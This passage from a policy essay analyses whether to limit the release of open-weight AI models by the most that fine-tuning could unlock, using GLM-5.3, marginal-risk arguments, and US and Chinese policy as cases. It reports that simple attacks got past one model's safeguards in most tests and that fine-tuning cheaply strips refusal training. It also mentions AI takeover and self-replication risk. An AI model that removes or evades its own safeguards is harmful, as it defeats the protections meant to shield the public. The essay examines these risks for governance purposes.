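Better software around a model can also make it more capable. A model that attacks a computer network needs a program to run its commands, keep its notes and let it try again after a failure. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model does not show how much it would gain from such tools. For many of its tests of GLM-5.3, Z.AI used Claude Code, a coding tool made by its competitor Anthropic. A released model can therefore improve because of work by companies that had no part in making it.

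New data can undo a developer's filtering, because the missing material becomes cheaper to gather once somebody publishes a well-organised collection.

The last reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cheaply provides good demonstrations, which the locked-model experiments needed most. Each new, stronger model could be used to train any model whose weights were released before it.

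In June 2026, researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might have progressed rapidly because it was an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Note's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios article. Rapid progress is weak evidence of distillation, because a company that had simply become good at post-training would also progress quickly. Z.AI attributes the gains in its next model to more post-training, which could include distillation. The model card for GLM-5.3 does not list the sources of the model's training data.

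The ceiling of a released model doesn't depend on who is right about GLM-5.2. Terms of service that forbid distillation won't deter an attacker. Refusals are more of an obstacle, because an attacker can't easily use a closed model that refuses questions about weapons to train another model on that subject. But the attacker can still use the closed model's outputs to train general reasoning and programming, and could get the rest from a strong open-weight model.

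Such a teacher may be available soon. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose testers measure a ceiling of 52 for a model, the threshold is 60, and every tenfold increase in the effective budget adds 4 points. The effective budget is the attacker's computation multiplied by the improvement in how efficiently people use it, so better methods increase it even if the attacker uses no more computation. Compute-equivalent gain similarly treats a better method as extra training.

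The model is 8 points below the threshold, which is two tenfold increases, so an attacker would need 100 times the effective budget. If efficiency grows threefold a year, that takes about 4.2 years. More generally, let T be the threshold, S the measured score, e the amount by which the testers underestimated the ceiling, k the points gained per tenfold increase, and g the yearly growth in efficiency. The time until the model reaches the threshold, in years, is

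t = (T − S − e) / (k × log₁₀ g)

| Yearly growth in efficiency | If the measured score is right | If the true ceiling is 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |

With these numbers, a 5-point error shortens the time more than doubling the growth rate does. A regulator who can fund only one improvement should fund a better search rather than a better forecast.

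The growth rates are the least certain part of the estimate. The threefold rate comes from an estimate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, and the sixfold rate is a faster case for comparison. Such trends describe how efficiently developers train models from scratch, and applying them to fine-tuning assumes that it improves at the same pace. Fine-tuning might improve more slowly if good data is the main obstacle, or faster because experiments are cheap enough for thousands of people to run them.

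The figure of 4 points per tenfold increase in effective budget is also invented, and 8 points would halve every time in the table. Z.AI gained 30 points on ExploitBench in about two months. At 4 points per tenfold increase, that would have required more than 30 million times the effective budget, so the real rate on that test must be much higher. Progress may also come in jumps, in which case the model could cross the threshold long before a smooth formula predicts.

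### Margins, expiry dates and retesting

A regulator can require a safety margin between the measured ceiling and the threshold. To last for L years, the margin has to cover the testers' error and the expected rise:

margin = e + k × L × log₁₀ g

With the same numbers and a 5-point error, the regulator needs a margin of about 14.5 points for five years of protection at threefold growth, and 20.6 at sixfold. It would permit release only if the measured score was below about 45 at threefold growth, or 39 at sixfold. For ten years, the margins are about 24 and 36 points.

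No margin lasts forever if the ceiling keeps rising, so choosing a margin means deciding how long the protection needs to last. That depends on what people will do with the time. If laboratories that make DNA to order need three years to start screening all their customers, a margin that lasts four may be enough. Tse and colleagues add that several releases can each look acceptable while their combined risk becomes substantial, so a margin that suits one model may be too small for a series.

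A safety margin blocks some models that would never have become dangerous. Those who lose access include hospitals that want to keep patients' data on their own machines, people who want to adapt a model to a language that large companies ignore, and security teams that need a model they can run themselves. If the margin proves too large, the regulator can permit the release later, but it cannot undo a release that too small a margin allowed.

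An expiry date on approval makes sense for a closed model, because the company can switch the model off when the date passes. For open weights, expiry could oblige large hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop offering the model, but people with copies would keep using them. Expiry would burden law-abiding businesses most, since they would have to replace a model that attackers could still run.

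An expiry date is more useful before release. A regulator could decide that a test result is valid for, say, three months, and require the developer to repeat the test if it hasn't published the weights by then. Repeating the test takes more work and may delay the release, but it prevents a company from relying on a result that newer methods have made outdated.

A model's ceiling can rise even when its developer has changed nothing, so the model should be retested when someone publishes a much better fine-tuning method, as well as when the developer changes something. A bad result can stop a developer from releasing a model, but after release it can only serve as a warning. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model proves too dangerous, the rest of society has to respond. Software companies can patch flaws sooner, and DNA suppliers can tighten their checks. But somebody has to pay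 for repeated tests of old models, and a developer that has moved on to newer ones has little reason to volunteer.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop at any step before the last. GLM-5.3 is the most prominent recent case. Z.AI's delay for testing by security partners ran from 14 to 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

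The delay gave defenders a short head start. Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, Axios reported. Two weeks is enough time to fix some of these flaws, but much too short to get the fixes installed on every machine that needs them.

Z.AI also added safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that these included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the screening and monitoring. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and fine-tuning removes it cheaply, so none of these measures would much lower the ceiling on what the model could be fine-tuned to do.

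Outsiders published their main findings only after the weights were public:

- **17 September:** CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
- **29 September:** Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells a competing closed model, and says the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models.
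- **Late October:** Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, its best result so far for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- **30 October:** Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

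The first of these findings came 20 days after the weights were released, and the last came 63 days after. Some of that time was spent writing reports, and a tester with earlier access might have finished sooner. Even so, a two-week delay was too short for any of them to influence the release. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month and three fine-tuned versions.

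Outsiders disagreed about how serious the threat was. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, based on early tests of other open-weight models such as Kimi K3, that the threat may be smaller than feared. Irregular's result supports a position between the two, since the model completed some realistic attacks but failed at most.

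Z.AI fixed the length of the delay when it announced the model, before its partners had reported anything. A stage is more useful if it ends when the tests are complete, and if the developer has said in advance which results would make it keep the weights private. The developer could also add a stage in which outsiders fine-tune the model through the developer's service. Hundreds of people could then search for dangerous adaptations while the developer kept the weights and recorded the best scores. This would tighten the lower bound more than having a few partners test the model as shipped. Legitimate users would have to wait longer, perhaps for months, and the developer would have to pay for the service and watch it closely for abuse.

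## Should the limit be absolute, or relative to what is already available?

A regulator measures a safety margin from a threshold, and so far that threshold has been a fixed score. An absolute rule like this prohibits the release of any model that fine-tuning could bring up to that score. A relative rule prohibits a release only if it adds materially to what people can already do. Only the absolute rule would prohibit releasing a model that is dangerous but no worse than one anybody can already download.

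Let C be the new model's ceiling in a dangerous domain, T the fixed threshold, P the highest ceiling among models whose weights are already public, and δ the largest increase that the regulator will accept. The absolute rule permits release if

C < T

and the relative rule permits it if

C − P ≤ δ

A relative limit has to compare the most that fine-tuning could get out of the new model with the most it could get out of models that are already public. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models, it fine-tuned only its own. Better fine-tuning methods also make the public models more capable even when nothing new is released, so under a relative limit someone has to keep retesting old models.

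### What marginal risk measures

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk they pose to society compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that accurately describes pathogens capable of causing a pandemic may add little risk, because the same information is on the public internet.

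Kapoor and colleagues propose a method with six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of the risk open models add, considers how easily society could improve its defences, and states the remaining assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

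They also assessed two risks themselves. They found that open models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without consent, because non-experts could use a fine-tuned model and good defences were hard to find. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models.

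The judgement about software flaws now looks out of date. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a web page. A skilled person could have attempted this too, so the experiment doesn't measure marginal risk directly, but such a person would probably charge far more than $1,000.

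A relative rule also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a new open model has a ceiling of 62, the best public model has a ceiling of 50, and the best closed model scores 75 with its safeguards switched off. The release raises the ceiling of downloadable models by 12 points but doesn't exceed what the closed model can do. But an attacker who uses the closed model has to get past its safeguards, so 75 is too high a baseline unless those safeguards are easy to evade. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such safeguards work. The best baseline is what an attacker could actually get from the closed model with its safeguards on, which only testing can establish.

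The difference can be large. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards with its own provides similar evidence.

In 2024 NTIA based its advice to the US government on marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government choose indicators for each risk, set thresholds for them, and consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Restrictions work best, NTIA observed, before a capability first appears in an open model, but that is also when the evidence of harm is weakest.

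### How small increases add up

A relative rule can permit a long series of releases that add up to an increase nobody would have accepted in a single step. In this invented sequence, the best public model starts with a ceiling of 50. The relative rule accepts an increase of up to 5 points, and the absolute rule has a threshold of 60. The third column assumes that every earlier model in the table is public.

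| Model | Ceiling | Increase over the best public model | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 4 | Permit | Permit |
| B | 58 | 4 | Permit | Permit |
| C | 62 | 4 | Permit | Prohibit |
| D | 66 | 4 | Permit | Prohibit |
| E, released without a test | 80 | 14 | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| F | 84 | 4 | Permit | Prohibit |

The first four models together add 16 points, more than three times what the relative rule allows in one release. After n lawful releases, the best public ceiling can be as high as P + nδ, which grows without limit as n increases. Model E then raises the ceiling in one release by as much as several lawful releases would have. Its developer may have been careless, or may work in a country without the rule. Either way, the relative rule would now permit a model at 84 that it would have prohibited a day earlier.

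Equal increases in a score may not add equal amounts of danger. If ten releases each increase the number of people who could carry out an attack by a quarter, that number grows more than ninefold. A four-point increase could also matter much more around 60 than around 50, if novices stop getting stuck at about 60.

Real models have followed a similar pattern, though the published scores are for models as shipped, without further fine-tuning. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in June 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July, and GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent in August. In the simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. A regulator who accepted increases of up to 10 points on ExploitBench would have allowed the release of Kimi K3, which scored 8 points above GLM-5.2. Compared with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3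 would then have seemed to add 22 points, although it added 30 to what had been public ten weeks earlier.

Fixing P at the best public ceiling on one chosen date would keep the increases from adding up to more than δ. But the rule would then be absolute, with a fixed threshold of P + δ, or 55 in the example. A regulator could instead allow a limited increase each year, based on how quickly defences improve.

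The absolute rule can instead be too strict. After model E is public, it still prohibits C and D, even though they are less capable than E, which anyone can download. Their developers lose the benefit of publishing, and attackers use E instead. The prohibition might still help if C or D were much cheaper to run, since E could need a rack of expensive chips that few attackers have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

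Many open releases match what a closed model could do some months earlier, so the length of that lag affects how either rule would work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British government's estimate of the lag from July 2026. AISI tested the models on 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and on attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model, matched Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier, on the separate tasks. In the simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

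Other groups have found similar lags. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several cyber tests into one index and applied it to the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the lag in general capability since January 2026.

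| Measurement | Open model | Closed equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | Leading open models | Leading closed models | 4 months on average |

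The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate it by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then mean a true lag of nearly eight. The error matters less for AISI's estimate, which comes from the institute's own tasks.

For a ceiling rule, the lag is probably shorter than the lag in the table. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them, and an attacker could also fine-tune them.

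The lag in capability also leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A relative rule based only on scores would treat the open model as adding nothing, although an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with it.

### What the lag means for each rule

Under an absolute rule, closed models give early warning, because an open model will probably cross the threshold within months of a closed one. NTIA calls this period the "policymaking runway". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July.

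AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is the next such warning. It reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. If open models lag by four to seven months, counted from the report's publication on 1 December, one would reach the same level between April and July 2027. A government that considers a model with this ability too dangerous to publish has until then to adopt a threshold.

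The effect of a relative rule depends on whether the baseline includes closed models. If it includes them at full strength, almost every open release passes, because open models trail closed ones. If it includes only open models, the rule mainly restricts whichever developer is in the lead. That developer could wait until a rival elsewhere publishes a similar model, then lawfully release its own. The rule would give developers a reason to let others release first, and the capability would become public anyway as soon as one developer ignored the rule.

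The lag also gives defenders time to prepare, and the value of that time differs between domains. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after announcing that model, Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks. Five months is long enough to find and fix many flaws. But the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can still exploit a flaw after a fix exists, so the time needed to deliver fixes matters too.

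A delay of a few months would achieve much less in biology than in cybersecurity, because developing a vaccine or getting every DNA supplier to screen its customers takes years. A government might therefore accept a required delay for cyber capability, during which defenders use the closed models, but still want a fixed threshold for biology.

### The case against any ceiling

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument about openness in general. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter on open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter accepts that they carry "real and distinct risks", but it argues against prohibiting open weights and asks governments to avoid premature restrictions. Several of its arguments also apply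 to a ceiling rule.

The basic complaint about a ceiling rule is that it restricts a general tool based only on what its worst user could do. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work will help thousands of honest biologists and perhaps one terrorist, but only the terrorist affects the result of the test. The marginal-risk method does not correct this either. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding the model.

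Open weights have substantial benefits. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and the maker cannot later change or withdraw the model. Scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Safety researchers need weights to study a model's internal activity, and AISI uses open weights in its own work. Sellers also find it harder to overcharge customers who can switch to an open model.

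An absolute limit could also eventually bar every capable open model, because developers cannot yet separate hacking skill from programming skill. Once the best closed models pass a cyber threshold, the lag between closed and open models implies that the best open models will follow within a year. From then on, developers could not lawfully publish the weights of a better programming model, while closed models kept improving.

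This would leave the most advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, and the letter warns that these companies would become single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers decide alone what their models may say and do, which matters more as people rely on AI for public debate and government. They also doubt that open models can do much about the concentration of chips and computing power, so openness reduces only part of the problem.

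Supporters of a ceiling can reasonably defend its focus on the worst user. After a release, that user has the weights permanently, and in biology one person could cause a pandemic. Having more honest users increases the benefits of a release but does not reduce that risk. A government can limit the benefits lost by applying the rule only to harms of that size and leaving fraud, spam and most other misuse to ordinary law.

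Data filtering could let strong general models stay below a threshold in biology, but not in cybersecurity, where a low threshold would amount to a ban on leading open models. A government that adopts a low cyber threshold should acknowledge that effect.

### Do open weights help defenders more?

The letter says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. It compares this to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison is weaker for weights, because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code to find a flaw and publish a fix.

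Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter a few days later. He rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to misuse a model. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

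Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The post's main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions.

Tests can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers would respond. The post also does not specify which results should stop a release. Mandatory testing would become a ceiling rule if testers fine-tuned the model first and the authorities could block a model that failed. Without the power to block it, testing would only inform the public of a danger before release made it permanent.

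Both sides have commercial interests, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell the chips or computing that people use to run open ones. But the letter's signatories also include OpenAI and Google, which, like Anthropic, sell closed models.

For cybersecurity, the evidence supports both sides. Selected defenders found thousands of flaws with a closed model, so they did not need open weights to find them. But the company chooses who gets access to a closed model, and it may leave out a small software project or a foreign hospital. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Z.AI for releasing GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards, also say that the model's capabilities can help defenders.

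Özcan and colleagues take a middle position. They would let developers keep publishing weights but require them to invest in safeguards that survive modification. They describe the existing methods as early-stage, and the attacks on tamper-resistant training so far give little reason to rely on those methods.

### Would restriction push use out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights could make AI use harder to supervise. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these offer AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. Most other countries cannot train an advanced model, but open weights let them run and adapt one themselves instead of renting it from a foreign company.

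Gomes expects that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody audits what they do. As evidence, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

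These examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a limit on publishing weights. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot uses something that already exists. If no developer publishes a model above the ceiling, people can get only weaker models through informal channels, unless someone steals a stronger model's weights or publishes them abroad. The argument is stronger against rules on use and against a rule that only one country adopts.

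Gomes proposes putting controls in the chips instead. New hardware would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly that it complied with the rules. The most capable models would run only on registered hardware that prevented unauthorised copies. This would still restrict those models, because weights that run only on registered hardware are not open in the usual sense. The records would also miss the small fine-tunes that remove safeguards.

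Gomes's point about dependence is harder to answer. A country that lost access to the best open models would need some other way to use AI on its own terms. Gomes considers monitored cloud services with subsidised access, which would let auditors check more of how the models are used. A ceiling rule would be fairer if the countries that imposed it helped pay for these services.

### Weighing deaths against benefits

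Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the study of password-locked models, tried in 2025 to put numbers on both sides. Greenblatt compared open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons with closed models that had the same capability and good safeguards. Greenblatt estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that publishing such open-weight models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation.

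The figure comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 deaths would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19, which Greenblatt's estimate allows for.

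At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights has economic benefits that large compared with offering the same model as a closed service. On this part of the calculation, the models should stay closed.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the larger danger of AI systems taking control from humans. Greenblatt puts the chance that this eventually happens at roughly 30 percent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average across possible futures. Open weights could help by letting outside researchers do safety work that needs full access to a model, and by showing the public what AI can do.

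The conclusion depends on effects too small to measure. With 8.2 billion people alive, 100,000 deaths are equivalent, in expected deaths, to a change of just over 0.001 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies. By this reasoning, people should favour open release if they believe a year of it reduces that chance by more than this, and oppose it if they believe it increases the chance. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also increase the danger, for example by helping outsiders make AI more capable.

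Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, which would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but also advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them. However, Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, perhaps by half, or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. The danger from bioweapons would also be much higher once models could help develop new ones faster. Greenblatt therefore accepts that some models are too dangerous to publish, but sets the limit higher than a rule based on help to amateurs would. The benefits of open release would also shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, which a government could require of any company it stopped from publishing weights.

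### A rule that uses both limits

A regulator could combine the two limits and prohibit a release only if its ceiling is at or above the threshold T and also above P, the highest ceiling of any model already public. Developers could then publish any model with a ceiling below T, and could publish one at or above T if its ceiling did not exceed P.

In the earlier sequence, this rule permits A and B and prohibits C and D. After somebody publishes E at 80, it permits C and D, since they no longer give an attacker anything new, but still prohibits F at 84. A careless release still does harm, but it doesn't make it lawful to release anything more dangerous than itself.

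Under a relative limit, the regulator would have to fine-tune the models already available as thoroughly as any new one. If it underestimated what they could do after fine-tuning, it would block harmless releases, and if it overestimated this, it would allow models more dangerous than those already available. It would also have to compare running costs, so that a cheap model did not pass merely because an expensive one had the same score. A release in any country increases what is available in all of them.

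## Where do the main governments stand on releasing weights?

No government yet uses tests of what fine-tuning could make of a model to decide whether developers may publish its weights. The European Union comes closest, because it asks developers of the largest models for a similar test, but it lets them choose their own limits. China has drafted a licensing step for new releases and plans to approve them automatically. The United States has no general rule on publishing weights. An agreement would have to start from these policies and the interests of countries that use open models but cannot train them.

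### The United States

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued an export rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many foreign recipients. The rule exempted published weights, as American export law generally does with published information, so a company would not have needed a licence to post such a model for anyone to download.

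The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have raised the limit and freed more closed models from control. But the rule relied on training computation and did not require anyone to test what fine-tuning could add.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The rule had also capped how much computing power many countries could buy. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma counts the reversal among the reasons other countries have to doubt the United States as a supplier (*Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026).

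US federal policy has since favoured openness. The *2025 AI Action Plan* leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and directs agencies to support open models. It also recommends testing frontier models for national security risks, but does not make publishing the weights depend on the results.

In 2026 the US administration drew up guidelines for a voluntary safety review of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American companies' open-weight models are exempt, and that in August the White House had no plans to publish the guidelines. The exemption is odd, because a company can correct a closed model after a mistaken release but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Perhaps officials reasoned that open models trail closed ones, so reviewers will already have seen similar capabilities.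 But reviewing a closed model reveals little about what other people could train an open one to do.

The release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 turned the debate towards Chinese models. Sharma describes three responses that the administration was reportedly considering or had left open:

- adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed foreign firms
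- an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models
- financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called "on the table"

All three restrictions depend on who made the model, and none requires measuring how dangerous it is. An American company could publish weights that can be fine-tuned to be just as dangerous and face no restriction.

Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that there were no detailed safety standards for American models at the time. Part of the dispute concerned commercial issues rather than safety. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, treats Chinese distillation of American models as theft of intellectual property, while David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warns that scrutiny of open models could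 entrench the largest companies. The industry letter against early restrictions had 32 signatories when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported it on 25 July, and more than 230 by September.

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As reported, the commitments cover how companies supervise themselves and do not limit the publication of weights. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both release open-weight models. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards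 for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include a test before release, if the administration wanted one.

### Are weights protected speech?

A law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

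The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the government's export licensing of it was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court also treated code as speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

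Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are the output of a training process and people can barely interpret them. The argument for calling weights speech is that developers make many choices about what a model learns and how it answers. A ceiling rule fits the reasoning in *Corley* fairly well because it depends on what the weights can be made to do. It would fit less well if officials could refuse a release for vague reasons.

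American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and it placed the burden of proof on the censor. If courts applied these rules to weights, the government would have to decide by a firm deadline, although a thorough search for dangerous adaptations may take months. It would also have to prove that a model exceeds the limit, and a single successful fine-tune could be enough proof.

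Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful. Every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

### China

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness in AI with security and control. Webster disagrees with some observers who took Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 as a commitment to open weights. Xi said countries must encourage "open source and openness", but he also called for awareness of risk, for keeping the technology secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

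China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so it presumably found the risks of releases such as Kimi K3 acceptable. According to Webster, it benefits because open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Webster adds that open models help developers that don't have enough chips to serve many users and train their next model at the same time, and that they undercut the prices of American rivals.

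Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already watches domestic networks closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason to change it. When Webster wrote in August, the British and American institutes had rated leading Chinese models well behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, and Z.AI had not yet published the weights of GLM-5.3.

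The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Policy analysts quoted by the *South China Morning Post* that month warned that regulation might soon change (Shen, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026).

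China's commerce and science ministries published a draft on 16 October 2026 that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but not those already published. Developers could still publish new models above that size under an automatic licence.

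China's commerce ministry says that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but selling access to it over the internet would not (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). For open-source releases, the ministry promises licences that take effect essentially on filing.

The size limit is a poor substitute for a ceiling. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have exceeded it, while a Chinese model the size of Inkling, with 975 billion, would not. Regulators can't tell from either figure whether fine-tuning could turn the model into a weapon. Özcan and colleagues accept size as a rough guide to capability but warn that it is no longer a perfect one.

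Two other entries in the draft do concern dangerous abilities. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. If officials applied these entries to any general model that could do such things after fine-tuning, they would resemble a ceiling rule for cyber capability. Officials probably intend something narrower, because the ministry also says that the great majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a further ban, which covers the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, whatever their test scores.

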